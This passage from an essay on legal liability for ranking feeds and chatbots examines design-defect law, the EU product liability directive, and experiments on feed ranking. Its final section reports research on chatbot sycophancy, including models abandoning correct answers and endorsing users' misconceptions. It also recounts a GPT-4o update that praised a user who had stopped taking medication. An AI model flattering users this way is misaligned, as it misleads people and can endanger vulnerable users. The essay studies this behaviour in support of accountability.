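The 15-year-old's lawyers don't have to settle this dispute, since they need to show that a different formula would have reduced her risk of an eating disorder, not that it would cure polarisation. If no variant of the formula would have helped, they would have to rely on a narrow exception in the Restatement's comments. It covers designs so plainly unreasonable that the plaintiff doesn't have to show an alternative, and the standard example is an exploding cigar.

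A negligent design claim does not require a product. Jurors would judge the company's decision to keep the first formula, using evidence of who had read the experiment's results, when, and what reasons they gave. K.G.M. won on this ground. Negligence is in some ways the more natural route for a claim about an objective, because choosing a formula is plainly something a company does, whether or not it sells the formula.

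But the plaintiff then loses the benefit of *Barker* and has to prove carelessness herself. A company that had never run the experiment might have a stronger defense than one that had, although her lawyers would argue that releasing an untested formula to children was itself careless. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) suggests that courts could hold AI companies liable without proof of fault, as they do for manufacturing defects, but concedes that tort law has mostly not moved that way.

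### Why lawyers would choose the objective

Somebody decided that the formula should multiply the 15-year-old's chance of returning by five, though no engineer decided that she should see any particular dieting video. The choice of multiplier probably left records, such as dated code, experimental results and notes from the meeting that approved the launch. The company can also replace the formula, and doing so is easier in a feed than in a chatbot.

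The formula also applies to every user, as a design defect should. This is not true of all objectives. *Algorithmic Harms* notes that the weights may vary between users. If the company had set a higher weight for teenagers, her lawyers would have to prove which weight applied to her, though the higher weight would probably help their case.

Another argument draws on the economic principle, described by Gabison and Xian, that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. They doubt that users are well placed to find defects in AI systems or able to correct them. For example, a teenager can put her phone down, but she can't see or change the formula.

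Mukherjee and Chang go further, proposing that courts treat a system's observable workings as evidence about the people behind it. The goals the system pursues would be a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety measures for care. They call this a legal fiction meant to trace responsibility back to developers and users without treating the software as a person. For the invented app, a court following this approach would look at the weight on next-day returns, what the app had predicted about this girl, and the missing penalty for regret.

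The proxies for foresight and care seem sound, because they rest on what the company's system had calculated and what the company had left out. Inferring intent from what a system pursues is riskier, because the system may pursue something the company didn't mean it to. A plaintiff claiming a design defect doesn't have to prove intent, though it would matter more if she asked for punitive damages.

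### Objections

Defendants can argue that every business wants customers to come back, and that a novel isn't defective because its chapters end on cliffhangers. This is a good answer to a complaint that says only that an app "was designed to maximise engagement", since that describes much of the internet. It is a weaker answer to the 15-year-old's lawyers, who accept that the company may seek viewers but object to its using one formula when it had tested a safer one. The comparison with novels is also limited, because a novelist doesn't measure each reader's reactions and change the book in response.

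A harder objection is that if the videos made the girl ill, her complaint is really about content that other people made, not about the formula. But many ordinary design defects also cause harm through something else. Bad brakes injure people when the car hits a wall or another car, and the brake manufacturer is still liable. The question is whether a different formula would have led to a different result.

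Even so, the formula is dangerous only in combination with certain videos, and it might do no harm on an app that carried only woodworking lessons. Courts can judge the formula by the videos it will foreseeably be used with, as they judge tyres by the roads people will foreseeably drive on, and the company knew what its app carried. The objection may still succeed under Section 230, the statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content, if a judge decides that the claim about the formula is really a claim about the videos.

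Chatbot companies can also argue that a trained model doesn't simply carry out its objective. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write that an AI agent's goals emerge from a mixture of pretraining, reinforcement learning, prompts and stored memories that no human fully controls or observes. National Law Review suggests developers may argue that nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming, so the usual tests for a defective design don't fit.

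The legal tests don't require a plaintiff to explain how a model composed a sentence. The plaintiff can instead compare how often two versions of the model flatter users, much as a drug trial can reveal a side effect before anyone understands its chemistry. This comparison costs more for a chatbot than for a feed, because someone has to train the model several times.

The last objection seems to me the strongest, because it accepts nearly everything that the plaintiff has said.

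A company can argue that its design includes the age limits, content filters and time reminders around the formula, and that a court should judge them all together. By the same reasoning, a powerful engine is acceptable in a car with good brakes. If a filter that removed videos about extreme dieting would have protected the girl at lower cost than a new formula, the natural conclusion is that the missing filter was the defect.

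Her lawyers could plead both, and sometimes they would be right to, because a filter catches only what its makers anticipated and the formula keeps promoting whatever gets past it. Comparing the two formulas with all the safeguards switched on would show whether the objective was the problem. If both then cause the same harm, it was not. With chatbots, the safeguard and the objective can't always be separated. By OpenAI's account, the safeguard that had restrained sycophancy in GPT-4o was a reward signal, which made it part of the objective.

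### The European Union's directive

In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes liability without fault for defective products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, which was corrected in May 2026). The directive defines software as a product. Its preamble, in the version prepared for signature, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), extends this to AI systems and to software that people use over the internet. An app can therefore be a product under the directive even though it is intangible.

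Information is still not a product, and the preamble gives the content of media files as an example of information. The app's ranking software would therefore be covered but the dieting videos would not, so claimants have a reason to focus on the ranking. It is less certain whether a chatbot's replies would be covered, because a company could argue that a reply is information, while a claimant could argue that it is the software's behaviour.

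An app that was on the market before the deadline stays under the old rules unless the company substantially modifies it. An update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification. Unless other product safety rules set the threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the company did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and must create or increase a hazard. Switching a feed from date order to an engagement objective might well qualify, but raising one weight from five to six probably would not.

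The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, this means medically certified damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. An eating disorder should qualify, but regret over wasted time would not. Compulsive scrolling is a doubtful case, because the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which the preamble refers to, includes gaming disorder but no equivalent for social media. The directive does not cover financial loss alone.

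A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, which covers the predictable behaviour of children, the needs of the intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that people may expect algorithms to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A chatbot company would therefore gain little in Europe by arguing that nobody fully controls what a model learns.

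A warning doesn't make a defective product safe under these rules. *Functional Misalignment* likewise holds that people aren't protected from a feed just because they fully understand how it exploits their impulses.

Claimants don't have to propose an alternative design, and the existence of a better product isn't enough to prove a defect. The 15-year-old's lawyers could use the second formula to show what was possible, but they would still have to persuade the court that the first was less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

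The rules on evidence may help claimants most. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. The company may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it already has. The owner of the invented app could have to hand over its formula and the results of its experiment in a form that a judge can follow. The rules do not clearly require a company to run new experiments.

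Courts must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them:

- They presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- They presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- They presume a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely.

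An engagement objective that works as intended is hardly an obvious malfunction, and a court will struggle to say what damage is typical of a bad objective until it has some earlier cases. The presumption for complex cases looks more useful. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of complexity, and claimants can benefit without explaining how the system works. The presumption is less generous to claimants than *Barker* in one respect. A claimant who uses it to establish a defect must first show that a defect is likely, whereas in California the company has to justify any design that caused an injury.

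A company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. For software that it can still update, the company must prove this for the whole time the product remains under its control. The owner of the invented app could not use this defence after its own engineers had found the problem.

All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Ireland, where several large platforms have their European headquarters, was among the seven.

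A press release of 9 October, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the Bundestag had passed Germany's new product liability law that week. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a state is late in implementing the directive, an injured person generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

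National laws will also differ on points that matter for claims about training objectives. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, while Germany will keep it. Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger the presumption in complex cases, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

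The directive leaves claims based on a company's fault to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

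## Experiments that change how a feed is ranked

A court applying *Barker* or section 2(b) needs to know what a different ranking formula would have done. In the hypothetical case, the company's own engineers had tested such a formula on teenagers and dieting videos. The published experiments on real feeds studied adults, and most measured political anger and hostility. They are much better evidence that ranking changes what people see than that it makes anyone ill.

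### Facebook's weights, 2018 to 2020

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Frances Haugen, a former employee, later leaked internal documents that gave the weights. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that a like counted for 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text for 5, and a substantial comment for 30. With those weights for likes and comments, the angry post in the earlier example would score 1.25 and the holiday photo 0.40.

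Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% because of the ranking change. If that is right, a ranking objective can change what people write as well as what the company shows. But this evidence did not come from an experiment, and the parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own tone.

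A later change to one signal is more informative. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that an angry-face reaction had once counted as much as five likes, and that Facebook cut its weight to zero in September 2020. According to the leaked documents, the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted some other weights at the same time, but this is still close to a comparison of two objectives on a real product, made by people who knew exactly what each objective contained.

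### Engagement ranking against date order

Outside researchers can't edit a platform's weights, so many of them compare its ranking with a feed in date order. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

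The tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average chosen tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The chosen tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Each person rated tweets from both feeds, so differences between people cannot explain these results. Whom people chose to follow cannot fully explain them either, because the chronological feed reflected the same choice.

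Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Participants rated Twitter's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. A company could cite the first figure as evidence that its ranking serves users. A plaintiff would answer that the relevant figure is the one for the kind of content that hurt her, because an average over the whole feed can conceal it.

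Researchers have found it harder to show effects on attitudes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. They compared these users with others who kept the normal ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the apps. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Yet the researchers detected no change in polarisation or other political attitudes.

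In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. If so, the ranking treated as normal in the experiment was milder than usual, and the experiment is poor evidence that Facebook's ranking is harmless at other times. The objection doesn't explain why attitudes stayed the same even though the content changed so much.

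*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from summer 2023 that randomly assigned US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Among the roughly 3,760 who had previously used the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on such opinions.

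The algorithm's influence seems to have lasted through the accounts people followed. Users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. Turning the ranking off does not undo those follows. The chronological feed of anyone who has used a ranked feed is therefore already affected by the ranking, and a null result from switching to it can't show that the ranking never had an effect.

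Only 24% of the sample had chosen a chronological feed, so they may differ from the rest. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the two groups to match on characteristics such as age and education. They accept that something they did not record, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of the difference.

Of the three comparisons set out at the start, these experiments with date order are the closest to switching a feature off. But X's algorithmic feed both reorders posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from accounts they don't, so Gauthier and colleagues measured the two effects together. A conservative post was about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and a liberal post about 3% more likely. The researchers could not establish the cause of this tilt. The engagement weights could produce it,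 but so could a deliberate boost, and a plaintiff would have to argue the two cases very differently.

### Replacing one objective with another

A chronological feed does not maximise anything, but it favours whoever posts most often. The Facebook results show that it can also increase the amount of content people see from untrustworthy sources. A lawyer looking for a reasonable alternative design will usually learn more from experiments that replace the engagement objective with another one than from experiments with chronological feeds.

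Milli and colleagues simulated such a replacement. From about twenty tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common, and the new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. If a company asks people what they want, some will ask to hear that they are right. Approval objectives in chatbots have the same weakness. A variant of the feed that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem.

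The simulation was easier than the real task. The researchers already had each person's answers, whereas a platform has to predict them. They were also choosing from a very small pool, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of it.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to isolating an objective. A team including William Brady of Northwestern University built three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed them by date, and a "diversified" one reduced the influence of extreme users. The team assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to the three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Because the researchers built the feeds themselves, they didn't have to infer what each one was maximising.

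Compared with a feed in date order, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). People who used the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The effect on content roughly doubled within weeks on the same platform, so an expert should be careful about applying an objective's measured effect in one month to another month.

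Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that the diversified feed showed fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement feed, though nobody had specifically told the algorithm to moderate content. But a summary of the methods of *Redesigning algorithms* lists toxicity reduction and the promotion of constructive dialogue among the feed's components, so the feed may have been designed to produce some of the improvement. Bluesky is also smaller than Facebook or X, and a company with more data on its users might build an engagement feed that amplifies outrage either more or less than this one did.

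On an artificial site, researchers can change the selection of posts and nothing else. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a two-stage experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues, in which 500 Americans first evaluated 72 short argumentative posts on topics such as religion and social media regulation. The researchers found that simple changes to how an algorithm selects posts affected the beliefs people formed. Such an experiment is less realistic than one on an actual platform, because participants aren't among friends and have no habit of returning.

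### Re-ranking a feed from outside

An experiment on a commercial platform generally needs the company's cooperation. Companies rarely give it, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from a New York University research centre. A browser extension avoids the need for cooperation by rearranging the feed after the platform sends it and before the user sees it.

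In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested changes to feed ranking on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, a few months before the 2024 election. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved flagged posts down in some participants' feeds and added extra flagged posts to others' feeds for a week. Each group had its own control group. Afterwards, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

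Pushing the posts down reduced exposure to them by 91%, and people warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more of the posts cooled toward the other party by 2.5 degrees. In short surveys inside the feed, anger was about 5 points lower among people who saw fewer of the posts and about 5 points higher among those who saw more, on another 100-point scale. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions when they asked again after the experiment.

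Every participant kept X's own ranking apart from one added rule, so pushing the posts down resembles adding a heavy penalty to the existing objective. The results are good evidence that hostile posts make readers more hostile, but weaker evidence that an engagement objective promotes those posts. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but posts flagged as hostile drew no more than moderate political posts. Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's ranking favoured hostility, but they defined it differently and studied an earlier version of the ranking.

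Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique for longer and on more people. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. They then tested the five on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Of the 9,386 people in the final sample, 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. The five alternatives were:

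- promoting posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- doing the same while demoting insults, moral outrage and the like;
- replacing political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties;
- replacing political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

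The first, second and fourth are forms of "bridging", which means favouring content that people on both sides of a divide can value.

Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. They also reduced a broader index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change would offset two and a half years of growth, though the effect on any one person is very small. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

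Only the ranking that demoted outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044) individually had a statistically significant effect on polarisation. Promoting constructive posts without demoting outrage had no significant effect, but the difference between that ranking and the one that demoted outrage was not significant either. If demoting outrage produces the effect, a plaintiff might need to propose only a penalty added to the existing formula, which is a much easier alternative to defend than a new feed.

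The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. The sample also leaned Democratic. Several of the rankings worked mainly with the 30 to 50 items that each platform had already picked. A company that built a bridging term into its own objective could draw on all of its content and might get a larger effect.

### Why feeds can change while attitudes do not

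In a 2020 experiment, showing Facebook users posts in date order changed what they saw but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. A feed is one of many influences on a person's politics, and party loyalties rarely shift in a few weeks. Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions about current events changed but partisanship and dislike of the other party did not. If they had asked only about partisanship and dislike of the other party, they would have reported that the algorithm had no effect on attitudes.

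Date order also changes several things at once, and their effects may cancel out. Fewer uncivil posts might have calmed Facebook's users while more posts from untrustworthy sources did the opposite. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how many hostile posts people saw, and they did find an effect on people's feelings about the other party. They removed nearly all of the hostile posts for one group and showed the other group only 23% more of them, and the two groups' feelings moved about as far in opposite directions. This suggests that the effect may not depend on making a large change, but the margins of error are too wide to tell how it varies with the amount.

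Small experiments can miss real effects. With a margin of error like the one in Piccardi and colleagues' first group, a true change of one degree would reach statistical significance only about one time in six. Defendants should therefore be wary of relying on a null result from a study of that size. The experiment on Facebook and Instagram was far larger, so chance is a much less convincing explanation for its null result.

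These field experiments also could not measure how people would change what they post in response to a new ranking. The researchers changed the feed for only some individuals, so the people writing posts had no reason to behave differently. The Polish party changed its posts because Facebook had changed the ranking for its whole audience. Stray and colleagues expect bridging to work better if a whole platform adopts it, because popular accounts would adjust to the new incentives. That is plausible, but accounts might also learn to imitate whatever the new formula rewards.

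For an injury claim, the changes in exposure may matter more than the null results on attitudes. A few people could be seriously harmed even if the average effect is zero, and these experiments were not designed to detect that.

### What the alternatives cost

In an earlier version of their study, Piccardi and colleagues reported that ranking hostile posts lower had no significant effect on engagement. The study was published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog's description of the published study, people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

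| Alternative | Measured cost compared with engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Date order on Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Much less time on the apps (Guess and colleagues) |
| Date order on X, 2023 | Engagement 0.06 standard deviations lower, not statistically significant (Gauthier and colleagues) |
| Fewer hostile political posts on X, 2024 | Somewhat less time, fewer posts seen and liked (ScienceBlog) |
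| Five prosocial rankings together, 2024–25 | 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 less on Reddit, but 19 more on X; slightly worse user experiences (Stray and colleagues) |
| Diversified feed on Bluesky, 2024 | No loss of enjoyment (Northwestern University) |

For someone who spends half an hour a day on Facebook, 22 seconds is about 1.2%, though participants' desktop use may have been much shorter than that. The increase on X is more surprising, because if a platform's ranking already maximised time spent, any change should reduce it. Stray and colleagues conclude that companies have not always found the best available trade-off between business and social benefit, so a defendant can't assume that a safer formula must cost it money. But the result depends on the formula, and the ranking that favoured posts of interest to both parties significantly reduced time on X.

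People whose feeds challenged stereotypes or included extra news reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.064 and 0.068 standard deviations respectively. Both rankings replaced or diluted posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. The ranking that demoted outrage reduced polarisation without a significant decline in users' reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five as an alternative design.

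Some alternatives are closer to what companies already do. A platform can ask a sample of users whether they are interested in a post, train a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and add the prediction to the ranking formula with its own weight. The second formula in the invented case worked this way. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms had built such models into their rankings and that doing so can keep more users coming back. This is the experts' judgment, not a published measurement. Survey answers are also much scarcer than clicks, which makes them harder to predict. But a company that already uses these predictions would struggle to argue that they are impractical.

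Another approach is to reward long-term value instead of immediate reactions. In an early version of the Twitter study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) mention a method by Agarwal and colleagues that uses the timing of people's return visits to judge whether recommendations match their considered preferences. The method fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model but fails for a person who returns compulsively. The formula that the 15-year-old's lawyers attacked already rewarded return visits, so an objective can favour long-term use and still be challenged in court.

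A company could also keep its engagement objective and try reducing the weight it gives to replies. Epstein and colleagues found that users of X tended to like and repost material that matched their own stated values. The posts they replied to matched those values much less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues did not test a lower weight, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

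The 15-year-old's lawyers couldn't simply offer one of these rankings as their alternative design. Stray and colleagues chose theirs largely to reduce hostility between political parties. A video that encourages a dangerous diet can be compassionate, full of personal stories and free of insults, so a bridging formula might even promote it. The lawyers would need results for a formula designed to reduce the kind of harm she suffered.

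## Experiments on chatbots trained to win approval

Outside researchers can't retrain Facebook's ranking system, but they can download a small chatbot, train copies of it on different objectives and compare the results. These chatbots are much smaller than the commercial ones that people sue over, and the experiments often use simulated users instead of real ones. Most of the evidence about training for commercial chatbots comes from the companies that make them.

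### What raters and reward models preferred in 2023

The research on raters that made OpenAI's risk foreseeable was public by October 2023, 18 months before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. The assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

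All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in that feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, though no feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

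A chatbot can't both agree with a mistaken user and tell the truth, so Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions and wrote replies that either endorsed or corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsements, but they lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, so a desire for flattery can't explain their choices. The endorsements were unusually convincing because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 drafts.

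Stronger optimisation had mixed effects. Drawing up to 32 answers from an Anthropic chatbot and keeping the highest-scoring one made the chatbot less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise text the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes.

The researchers also changed the scoring while keeping the drafts the same. They had a chatbot write deliberately sycophantic replies to the hardest misconceptions, then picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 replies to each. About 75% of the replies picked by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, whereas a perfect judge of truth would have left about 25%. For roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a false reply above an available truthful one, which is direct evidence of a fault in the reward. The experiment doesn't show how much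 sycophancy the reward adds in ordinary use, and Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

### How much comes from earlier training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much sycophancy is already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after supervised fine-tuning and then after training on preferences.

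| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user when giving personal advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in a later stage, which used reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards". These rewards are meant to depend on checkable answers, not on anyone's approval.

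If commercial chatbots develop the same way, a plaintiff who blames the approval objective may be blaming the wrong stage of training. Yang and colleagues argue that their findings make developers more responsible, because developers choose the sample answers. But the fault would then be in the training data, and the plaintiff would have to propose better data as the alternative design.

The approval objective may still have contributed indirectly. Larger commercial models that had been through preference training wrote many of the sample answers, so the small models may have copied flattery that an approval objective had produced earlier. Yang and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. This explanation would fit the results for personal advice, where scores rose from between 41% and 53% after pretraining to between 75% and 84% after fine-tuning. It fits less well with the first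 test, where all three models gave up correct answers less often after fine-tuning than after pretraining. Even on that test, SmolLM3's rate fell to 24.5% in an intermediate stage of training before fine-tuning raised it to 53.4%. Unlike GPT-4o, none of the three models was trained on users' clicks on replies to their own prompts.

Whose preferences a company collects also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, which makes chatbots as well as feeds, examined three public datasets of human comparisons. It classified agreement with the user by whether the facts supported it. The answers people preferred tended to be slightly more agreeable overall, often most clearly where the user was right.

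The differences were larger when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from competing chatbots, voters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to capture a range of values, participants preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. The topics and instructions also differed, so differences between the voters may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company that rewards approval has to decide whose approval to reward, and that decision is part of the objective.

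Of the researchers in this section, Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to changing only the objective. Developers often use a language model to grade answers against written criteria. The researchers trained copies of one small Llama model on the same prompts and by the same method, changing only these criteria. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, one set of criteria rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. A language model wrote the criteria from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, but its criteria for social harmony still rewarded avoiding contentious corrections when the user was factually wrong.

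After 1,000 training steps, the copies rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. The rewarded copies did so more often for all 20 values, and the gap grew steadily during training. An objective can therefore cause sycophancy when everything else is the same. But the three-point difference is a small part of the total, and the researchers had picked values that looked likely to increase sycophancy. Twenty values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

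### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Its engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them. The changes in the April update, including the reward for thumbs-up clicks, had each looked beneficial alone. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day.

Users soon posted alarming replies from ChatGPT. Georgetown Law describes one person who told it they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it began the rollback the next day.

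OpenAI says that its evaluations of the model's behaviour before release generally looked good, and that the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test required for release measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of ordinary users seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

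The trial with ordinary users was unlikely to reveal the problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal, so a chatbot that had become better at winning approval would tend to do well. A company that defends an approval objective by showing that users are satisfied has the same difficulty, because its evidence measures the approval that the chatbot was trained to win.

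*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published within days of the release, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer and more cautious account on 2 May, OpenAI said that each change might have contributed, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. OpenAI did not blame the thumbs-up signal alone in either account.

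Individual employees emphasised different causes. According to Georgetown Law, the model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects, while Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said the company had not used feedback with enough nuance. McLaughlin's explanation fits the quick improvement after OpenAI rewrote the prompt. But the new prompt removed only part of the problem, and OpenAI still thought it had to replace the model.

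OpenAI could find out how much the thumbs-up signal mattered by retraining the April model without it, but Georgetown Law found that, as of July 2025, the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification.

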